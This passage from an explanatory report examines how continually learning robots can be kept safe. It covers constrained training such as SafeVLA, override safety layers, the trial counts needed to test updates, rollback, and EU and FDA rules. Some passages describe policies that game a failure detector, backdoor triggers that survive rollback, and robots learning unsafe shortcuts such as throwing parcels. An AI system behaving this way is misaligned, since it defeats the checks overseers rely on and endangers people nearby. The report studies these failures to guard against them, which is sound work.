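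*SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) provides the best comparison for collisions among these studies. It reports safety violations by a simulated household robot before and after reinforcement learning that rewarded only the task. Violations rose from 14.0 to 43.4 per attempt when the robot had to find and fetch an object, but fell slightly on two simpler tasks. The robot also became much better at fetching, so some of the extra violations may have come from doing more in each attempt.

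Another of their tests rules out that explanation by giving the robots practically impossible goals, so that no policy succeeded. A model trained only by imitation averaged 14.6 violations, while one trained further for task success averaged 71.7. Training for success seems to have taught the robot to keep trying when it should have stopped.

The evidence is still limited, because it comes from a few models and none of these studies measured how hard a robot presses or grips.

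### SafeVLA and constrained learning

Developers can correct the reward by subtracting points for unsafe behaviour, but they have to decide how many. The robot will still collide with things to go faster if the penalty is too small, and it may learn to do nothing if the penalty is too large. In constrained learning, the developer instead sets a limit on unsafe behaviour, and the algorithm adjusts the penalty until the robot stays within that limit.

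Let $J_r$ be the policy's average reward per attempt, $J_c$ its average safety cost and $b$ the limit. The aim is to maximise $J_r$ while keeping $J_c \le b$. Training does this by maximising

$$J_r - \lambda\,(J_c - b)$$

where the multiplier $\lambda$ is the current price of a violation. After each round, the program changes the price, usually by a rule such as

$$\lambda_{\text{new}} = \max\left(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(J_c - b)\right)$$

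with $\eta$ setting the size of the change. Suppose the limit is 2 violations per attempt, the robot averages 5, and $\eta$ is 0.1. The price then rises by 0.3. If a shortcut earns one extra point of reward but causes one extra collision, it stops being worthwhile once the price passes 1, which takes four rounds from zero if the average stays at 5. When the average falls below the limit, so does the price, and the robot can take more risks again.

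Zhang and colleagues trained their policy in a large collection of simulated homes. They counted violations, such as colliding in a tight corner, damaging fragile objects near the target, or touching a lit stove, and set the limit at 20% of the number reached with task-only training. The table gives the success rate and the average number of violations per attempt.

| Task | Starting model | Task-only training | SafeVLA |
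| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Find an object | 43.0%, cost 13.5 | 82.2%, cost 12.4 | 86.5%, cost 1.9 |
| Pick up an object | 86.0%, cost 10.3 | 91.2%, cost 7.1 | 92.8%, cost 0.4 |
| Find and fetch an object | 14.0%, cost 14.0 | 60.5%, cost 43.4 | 63.7%, cost 8.1 |

Across the three tasks, the safety cost was 83.58% lower than with task-only training, and average success rose from 78% to 81%. Making the robot safer therefore did not make it less useful in these tests. Several fixed penalties did worse than the adjustable one, because those that met the limit resulted in a lower success rate.

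The robot still committed about eight violations in an average fetching attempt. It also needed to practise around hazards. When Zhang and colleagues trained it in single rooms without the special hazards, its cost on the first task was 5.0 instead of 1.9. Practising around hazards is acceptable in simulation, but letting a household robot learn about knives by knocking them off tables would not be. The team also ran a trained policy on a physical two-armed robot and report that it avoided obstacles as it had in simulation, but they give no figures.

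A limit on the average penalty also permits rare disasters. Suppose a robot receives a penalty of 1 for bumping into a wall and 1,000 for injuring a person. One injury in 10,000 attempts adds only 0.1 to the average penalty, which fits easily under a limit of 2. If the developer raised the penalty for an injury to 100,000, the same injury rate would break the limit. But the program can only respond to injuries that occur in training, and about 90% of rounds of 1,000 attempts would contain none. The weight training gives to penalties would fall in most rounds and then jump after an injury had happened.

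SafeVLA reduced the extreme costs as well as the average. In the distribution that Zhang and colleagues plotted, no attempt had a cost above 10, and the highest cost was about 1/35 of the highest under task-only training. This is encouraging, but the method does not guarantee it.

Newer methods are meant to act earlier. *ShieldVLA* (2026) trains a critic to estimate whether the robot can still stay safe from its current position. Near the edge of the safe region, training rewards recovery instead of the task. The paper reports an average safety cost 57% lower than SafeVLA's, with higher task success. To reduce the danger of practice, *SafeDojo* (2026) trains the policy on video predicted by another model. Both methods depend on a learned estimate of danger, which can be wrong in situations missing from its training data.

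### A fixed layer that overrides the policy

A developer can also leave the policy unchanged and add a layer that checks each movement before the motors carry it out. *VLSA* (2025) argues for such a layer on the grounds that reinforcement learning treats safety as a preference and has no explicit way to enforce a boundary while the robot works.

A simple rule for keeping a robot's hand away from a person shows how this can work. Let $d$ be the distance between them in metres, and let $v$ be the speed at which the hand approaches. The layer allows only

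$$v \le 2\,(d - 0.3)$$

At a distance $d$ of 0.5 metres, the hand may approach at a speed $v$ of up to 0.4 metres a second. At 0.35 metres the maximum is 0.1, and at 0.3 metres it is zero. If the policy commands a higher speed, the layer reduces it to the maximum. Since $d$ shrinks at the rate $v$, the gap $d - 0.3$ can't shrink faster than $e^{-2t}$, so it never reaches zero. This holds for any policy, however badly trained, so the proof still applies each time a fleet changes its policy.

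The proof assumes that the person stands still, that the sensors measure $d$ correctly and that the arm can slow down at once. If someone leans towards the robot, the layer can stop the hand but may not be able to move it away in time. The rule also doesn't cover what the hand is holding, so a robot could follow it while pouring bleach into a bucket of another cleaner.

To catch dangers of that kind, Chen and colleagues used a general vision-language model that checked the camera image and the instruction and could stop the robot's arm from moving. It caught every electrical, fire and privacy hazard in their tests but none of the property hazards, such as throwing away a wallet. Averaged over all seven categories, it caught 77% of dangerous tasks and wrongly stopped 10% of safe ones. It is useful as an extra check but much less certain than the distance rule.

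Such a judge can also lose accuracy when the policy changes. *No Free Checker* points out that a failure detector's statistical guarantee holds for the policy its developers calibrated it on, and weakens once a policy trains against the detector. If the robot earns its reward only when the judge lets it finish, training will favour failures that the judge doesn't detect. Developers can reduce this problem by keeping the judge's decisions out of the reward and recalibrating the judge for each release.

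It is probably best to combine training that makes dangerous movements rare with a fixed layer that stops the ones a simple physical rule can describe. Recording the layer's interventions is also useful, because a sudden increase after an update shows that the policy has become worse, even if nobody has been hurt.

### How many trials an update needs

Some dangerous behaviour will get past both, so someone has to test each version. Suppose a new policy completes $n$ independent trials without a dangerous failure. If its true failure rate is $p$, the chance of such a clean run is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

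$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

AGIBOT's researchers used 120 trials to measure success after fleet learning. Even if all 120 succeeded, the failure rate could still be as high as 2.5%. To show that it is below one in 10,000, a developer needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. At four minutes per trial, 16 robots would need more than five days of nonstop work. The 96 robots that packed phones made 9,834 attempts in a day, so they would need about three days.

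The result would apply only to the version tested. If that fleet received ten updates a day, each version would be used for about 980 attempts. Even if none of those attempts failed dangerously, the upper bound on each version's dangerous failure rate would be about 0.3%, or one in 330 attempts. At 9,834 attempts a day, a fleet failing at that rate would have about 30 dangerous failures a day.

If 30 successive versions each complete 1,000 trials without a failure, the combined 30,000 trials show only that the average failure rate across the versions is below one in 10,000. One version could still have a rate of 0.3% if the others were perfect. Pooling the trials to judge the newest version means assuming that the latest update did no harm, which is what the test should establish.

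Frequent updates also give bad versions more chances to pass testing. A policy that fails dangerously in 2.5% of trials has about a 1 in 20 chance of completing 120 trials without a failure. If a learning system produced 20 such versions, at least one would probably pass.

Developers can test more efficiently by staging rare, dangerous situations. If a child's hand comes near the gripper in one attempt out of 1,000, random testing would need about 120,000 attempts to include 120 such moments. The developer can instead stage 120 of them with a dummy hand. If the robot never touches it, the 2.5% bound applies to those moments, which means at most one collision in 40,000 attempts overall. This calculation depends on the one-in-1,000 estimate and on the dummy being realistic. Staging also works only for situations that someone thinks of, and hardly anyone would think of putting a red mug on the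 table to look for a hidden trigger.

### Regression tests, staged release and rollback

A regression test repeats old tests on a new version to check that it can still do what the previous version did. For a learning robot, the tests should include situations where the right action is to stop or refuse, along with every dangerous failure the fleet has had. They should record harm separately from success, since the drawer robot opened more wrong drawers even as it got better at the task. Many of the tests can run in simulation overnight.

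Regression tests are good at catching known faults that return, but worse at catching new ones. They also become less useful if developers use them to choose between versions, because the chosen versions will be those that happen to suit the tests. Hiding some tests from the people and programs that do the training slows this decline.

A staged release, which starts with a few machines, limits the harm from faults that the tests missed. Suppose a new version does something dangerous once in 1,000 attempts, and a company has 1,000 robots that each make 100 attempts a day. The version would cause about 100 dangerous events on the first day if the company released it to every robot, but only about one if it started with ten.

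The smaller trial also gives less evidence. If one event is expected per day, there is a 37% chance of seeing none on the first day and a 5% chance of seeing none in three days. A fleet that replaces its policy every few minutes therefore can't use this method to find rare dangers.

However, a company doesn't have to release a policy as often as it trains one. The central computer could learn from the fleet all day while the robots kept the same release for a week. The robots would repeat some mistakes for a few days longer. That may be too cautious for robots that pack phones, since most of their mistakes waste only a little time. For a robot that works near children, waiting a week seems worthwhile to get enough trials to test the update.

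Rollback means returning every machine to an earlier version. It is quick and works even when nobody yet understands the fault. But it can't undo an injury, and it brings back any problem the newer version had corrected. If Waymo had rolled its cars back from the November release to the previous one, the fault that made them drive around school buses would have returned.

In a system that keeps learning, restoring the old weights may not remove a bad habit. If bad corrections remain in the store of past experience, the next round of training can teach the policy the same habit again. A critic that has learned to favour a wrong movement, or a bad lesson written in the robot's memory, can also bring it back. For each release, the company therefore has to save the weights, the critic, the memory and a list of the training data, and restore them together. This will not remove a fault that came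 with the original pretrained model, because a trigger like the one in *BadVLA* could be present in every saved version.

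## What the law asks of machines that change after approval

Approval is normally based on tests of one version of a machine. Before selling a machine in the European Union, the manufacturer checks its design against safety requirements, in some cases with an outside assessor, and then puts the CE mark on the machine. A robot that retrains every week may start to behave differently from the version that was checked, so lawmakers have had to decide which changes require a new check.

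The main EU law for robots is *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation. It applies from 20 January 2027, replacing a 2006 directive. It covers factory and warehouse robots but not cars, aircraft or machines built for temporary use in research laboratories. It also excludes household appliances covered by the EU's rules for electrical or radio equipment. A home robot such as 1X's NEO could fall under those rules instead, because a humanoid that folds laundry and connects to Wi-Fi might count as a household appliance.

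### Self-evolving behaviour

The regulation's strictest rule on learning covers systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure a safety function. A safety function is a protective measure, such as stopping a robot arm when someone steps too close, whose failure could increase a risk. A notified body, an independent assessor authorised by a member state, must examine these systems, whether the manufacturer sells them separately or builds them into a machine. For an ordinary device that detects people, such as a laser scanner, the manufacturer can do the assessment itself if it fully applies the relevant European standards.

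The regulation does not define self-evolving behaviour, and people dispute whether the term covers a network that stops learning before sale. The European Union justifies outside assessment in the recitals, which give the reasons for the law, by citing these systems' opacity, autonomy, connectivity and dependence on data. It exempts software that cannot learn and is programmed only to carry out certain automated functions. A network frozen before sale no longer learns, but its behaviour was not programmed line by line.

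Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, reads the term as covering frozen networks. The Danish Technological Institute's *Type examination of machines that use AI for safety functions* uses a working definition that includes training before the machine enters service. This reading seems better because a frozen network is as opaque and dependent on data as one that still learns. But both organisations sell assessments and would gain from a broad definition, and a court might give more weight to the words "incapable of learning".

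The European Commission is preparing a non-binding guide to the regulation. The guide's editors had not yet agreed on the text about AI safety functions, according to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, last updated on 11 November 2026.

### Limits, records and correction

Further requirements apply to the control system of any machine with self-evolving behaviour that works with some autonomy, even if the learning has nothing to do with safety functions:

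- The control system must not make the machine act beyond its "defined task and movement space".
- Software that ensures a safety function must be able to record data on its safety decisions, and the data must remain available for a year.
- People must be able to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe.

A movement limit is easy to enforce, because a short program can compare every command with the permitted range. A task limit depends on how the manufacturer words it. If the task is "move parcels from the shelf to the box", a robot that learns to throw them is still within the limit. If the manufacturer adds that the gripper may release a parcel only when something supports it, throwing breaks the limit, and a test can detect it.

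The regulation also requires a five-year log of the safety software versions uploaded after sale. If someone is hurt and an authority investigates three years later, the log should show which version the robot was running, but the data on what its detector registered may be gone. Both records serve only to demonstrate compliance to authorities, so a company that wants to retrain on the detector data would probably need a separate legal basis for keeping it.

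The regulation also bars both the machine and its operators from changing the machine's settings or rules, even during a learning phase, if the change could lead to a hazardous situation. Parameters must not change "in an uncontrolled way" where that could be dangerous. The X-15's adaptive controller would have failed this requirement if the regulation covered aircraft.

### A warehouse robot retrained every week

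Suppose a warehouse robot picks up parcels with a learned grasping policy. A separate system uses cameras and a neural network to detect people, and stops the arm when anyone comes within 1.5 metres. Every Sunday the manufacturer retrains the grasping policy on the week's rollouts and releases the new version.

The grasping policy does not ensure a safety function, so no notified body has to examine it. The manufacturer assesses the risks itself, including those that it can foresee from the planned retraining. It needs a new assessment later only if a release is a "substantial modification", which means that all of these conditions hold:

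1. The manufacturer did not foresee or plan the change.
2. The change affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
3. The robot now needs guards or protective devices that require a change to its safety control system, or extra measures to keep it stable or strong enough.

Weekly retraining on similar parcels was planned, so it does not meet the first condition. Suppose that in week 30, retraining produces a policy that throws small parcels because this saves time. Nobody planned this, a parcel could hit a person standing outside the stopping zone, and the robot needs a larger zone or a new interlocked fence. Releasing that policy would be a substantial modification. If the new policy instead drops parcels more often, the risk has increased, but the release would not be a substantial modification as long as the existing fence still protects people. The manufacturer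 must still correct a robot that no longer meets the safety requirements, which it can do only after noticing the problem.

Whoever makes a substantial modification takes on the manufacturer's duties. A warehouse company that fine-tunes a robot's policy on its own data could therefore become legally responsible for the robot's compliance. Private owners who modify a machine for their own use are exempt.

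Retraining the person detector is different because the detector uses machine learning to ensure a safety function. A notified body must assess the detector, though not the rest of the robot, according to the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs)* (2026). A type-examination certificate, which approves a particular design, lasts at most five years. Under the type-examination procedure, the manufacturer must report changes that may affect compliance and get them approved. New weights could make the detector miss people whom the old version detected, so weekly retraining could require 52 approvals a year.

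The manufacturer can instead choose full quality assurance, in which the notified body approves and audits the manufacturer's system for designing and testing its products. This suits frequent retraining better, because the notified body can concentrate on how the manufacturer trains and tests each version. It is not yet clear whether notified bodies will accept new weights every week on that basis.

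The legal requirements depend on what the learned behaviour does. If the grasping policy also slows the robot near people, and the manufacturer relies on this in its risk assessment, the policy ensures a safety function and needs outside assessment too. In *Einsatz von KI im Maschinenschutz*, an article on AI in machine protection, Beckers (2025) considers it difficult at present to prove rigorously that AI systems are safe. He recommends using AI for assistance functions that make no formal contribution to reducing risk. The policy could still slow the robot near people, but the risk assessment would rely on a conventional scanner for protection.

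That is a sensible design if the scanner is good enough on its own. But later training could remove the robot's learned caution. For example, training a simulated household robot only for task success made it commit more safety violations. Because the manufacturer never relied on the learned caution, the law might not require a new assessment, even though people near the robot would be less safe.

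### The AI Act and the 2026 Omnibus

Under Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, a general law from 2024, developers of high-risk systems that keep learning must remove feedback loops or reduce them as far as possible. In a feedback loop, a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs. Suppose the person detector misses 10% of crouching workers, and the company trains the next version on images labelled by the detector itself. One in ten images of a crouching worker is then labelled "nobody there", and the new version learns the mistake. Labels from people or from a different kind of sensor would break the loop.

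Article 43 requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, but exempts changes to a learning system that the provider determined in advance and documented at the first assessment. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) notes that the assessment procedures still assume a system is tested at one point in time. The Commission has not settled whether drift counts as foreseen if the provider knows its limits but not the course it will take. A promise that detection will stay above 99% describes an acceptable result but not the change itself, so a cautious provider would also document the data, the training method and the tests.

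In July 2026 the EU amended the Act with a regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI. It postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It also removed machinery from the Act's full high-risk regime, so Articles 15 and 43 will not apply directly to the warehouse robot.

Most of the requirements will return through the Machinery Regulation. The amending text, in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, obliges the Commission to add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI that apply by 2 August 2028. These must reflect a list of AI Act provisions that includes Article 15, so the rule on feedback loops should then apply to robots. Article 43 is not on the list, so robots keep the Machinery Regulation's own test for modifications. That test is looser than the AI Act's because an unplanned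 change counts only if it also requires new protective measures.

In *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, EUROGIP expects that manufacturers will in principle no longer need a separate assessment under the AI Act. DIGITALEUROPE, an industry association that had campaigned on the issue, estimates in its statement *AI omnibus* (2026) that this will save a typical smaller firm up to €600,000 in the first year. Medical devices stay under both sets of rules, so Article 43 will still matter for a surgical robot that learns.

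Notified bodies must assess learned safety functions from January 2027, but after the change the detailed AI requirements may not apply until August 2028, more than 18 months later. In a *Joint industry position*, manufacturers asked for the outside assessment to be delayed by at least 24 months, but the Omnibus did not delay it. Firms whose machines have a valid certificate under the old directive will have less to do. They can get a supplementary certificate covering only the new AI or cybersecurity requirements, according to the minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026).

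### Planned changes to medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve a medical device together with a series of future changes to it. Congress gave the agency this power in December 2022, and FDA guidance from December 2024 explains how to use it for AI. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan that describes the intended changes, explains how the company will collect data and retrain, test and release each version, and assesses the benefits and risks. A new version can go into use without a new application only if it stays within the plan and passes its tests.

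A similar plan for the person detector might allow retraining on new warehouse images, provided the cameras and network design stayed the same. Each version would have to detect standing, crouching and partly hidden people at least as reliably as the version before it. Using the robot outdoors would require a new application. The plan would have to specify the kind of change and the evidence that would justify it, but not the new weights.

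The plan's value depends on its tests. If the test images include nobody in a wheelchair, a version that no longer detects wheelchair users could pass the tests every week.

The Machinery Regulation also treats planned changes more leniently, but for the grasping policy the manufacturer both writes and approves the plan, whereas the FDA reviews the plan before the first change. European practice on medical software used to be stricter about learning in use. *On Medical Device Software CE Compliance and Conformity Assessment* (2021) reported, from its authors' experience, that EU regulators favoured training the software during development and disabling further learning in use. The paper objected that this "severely limits" the technology's efficiency.

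### Learned and learning systems in aircraft and cars

The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap for AI safety distinguishes learned systems from learning systems. A learned system does not change after training, so the evidence gathered before approval still describes it in flight. A learning system keeps changing in operation and needs continuing assurance. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance on machine learning covers only models frozen at approval.

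Caltech's drone controller falls between the two categories, because its network is frozen but its coefficients change throughout the flight.

DGUV, the umbrella organisation of Germany's statutory accident insurers, makes a similar distinction for machinery but does not rule out learning in use. Under its testing arm's principle, continued learning must not have a dangerous effect on safety functions. That would allow the warehouse robot to keep improving its grasp while its person detector stayed fixed.

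UN Regulation No. 156 has governed software updates for road vehicles since 2021 in countries that apply it. The manufacturer needs an approved system for managing updates. Before each release, it must check whether the update affects anything covered by the vehicle's approval and, if so, return to the approval authority. An identification number links the approved functions to their software. Draft UN rules on automated driving, which a working party agreed in January 2026, would add a structured safety case and monitoring in service.

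These rules suit a fleet that receives numbered releases, but they would be very hard to apply to cars that each learned separately. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles instead of seeking this approval, and the regulator steps in when it finds a defect, as it did before Waymo's school-bus recall.

### Frozen versions or planned changes

The case for frozen versions is that people can test them, and after an accident they can establish exactly what was running. The cost is that a known fault stays in service until the next release. Suppose a fault causes $c$ incidents a day and reviewing the correction takes $D$ days. The delay then costs $cD$ incidents. Without the review, suppose a fraction $q$ of updates introduce a new fault that causes $b$ incidents a day for the $R$ days until someone finds it and rolls the update back. If the review would catch a share $s$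 of these bad updates, and the incidents are equally serious, it prevents more harm than it causes when

$$s\,q\,b\,R > c\,D$$

If delaying an update leads to two extra incidents a day, a 30-day review leads to 60. Suppose one update in 20 is bad and causes 100 incidents a day, and the review would catch half of the bad ones. If the company would notice a bad update in three days without the review, the review prevents an average of 7.5 incidents per update and does more harm than good. If the company would take 30 days, the review prevents an average of 75, which is more than the delay causes.

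The case for quick updates therefore depends on how soon a company would notice a bad one. It would notice dropped parcels within hours, but it might not notice for months that a person detector misses one crouching worker in a thousand, because most of the workers it misses will not be in the arm's way. Even Waymo, with its large fleet, took weeks to trace the school-bus fault.

Pre-approval removes much of the delay, but only for changes that the plan covers. Weekly retraining on more parcels is easier to plan for than a robot finding an unexpected way to do its job, and finding better ways is the main attraction of reinforcement learning. A plan can partly deal with this by limiting the results instead of the method, for example by setting a maximum speed and banning the release of unsupported objects. The plan still needs enough trials to support its safety claims.

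Regulators could have a faster procedure for urgent corrections. A change that only makes a machine stop more often, such as a larger stopping zone around people, is usually less risky than one that lets it move faster, so a regulator could reasonably require fewer tests for it. The exception is when stopping is dangerous, as it is for a car on a level crossing.

### Which systems would fit which rules

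Few of the learning systems described so far were built for any of these procedures. The table matches each system to the approach that suits the way it changes, regardless of which country's law applies.

| System | What changes in service | Closest fit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Waymo's cars, Figure's Helix 2.5 | Nothing until the next release | Frozen versions, with a check of each release |
| Physical Intelligence's RECAP | Policy weights, after each round of practice | A pre-approved plan with fixed tests for each round |
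| AGIBOT's LWD fleet | Policy weights, often within a minute | The Machinery Regulation's planned changes, if a separate fixed system protects people |
| Caltech's drone | A few coefficients, continuously | Approval of the frozen network, with proven bounds on the coefficients |
| LEXP and ASPIRE | Written lessons or program code | No good fit yet |

LWD could also follow a pre-approved plan if it tested each version automatically before release, which would be much easier with weekly releases.

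Systems that store written lessons are hard to regulate. After a lesson has changed a robot's behaviour, an aviation regulator might still find the model frozen, and a vehicle authority might still find the approved software installed. The Machinery Regulation fits these systems better, since it refers to self-evolving "behaviour or logic" and requires machines to collect evidence of changes to their software or its configuration. A file of lessons could count as configuration, though no official guidance confirms this. A manufacturer could avoid this uncertainty by treating the lessons as part of each release, but the robot would then have to wait for the next release to use anything it had learned.
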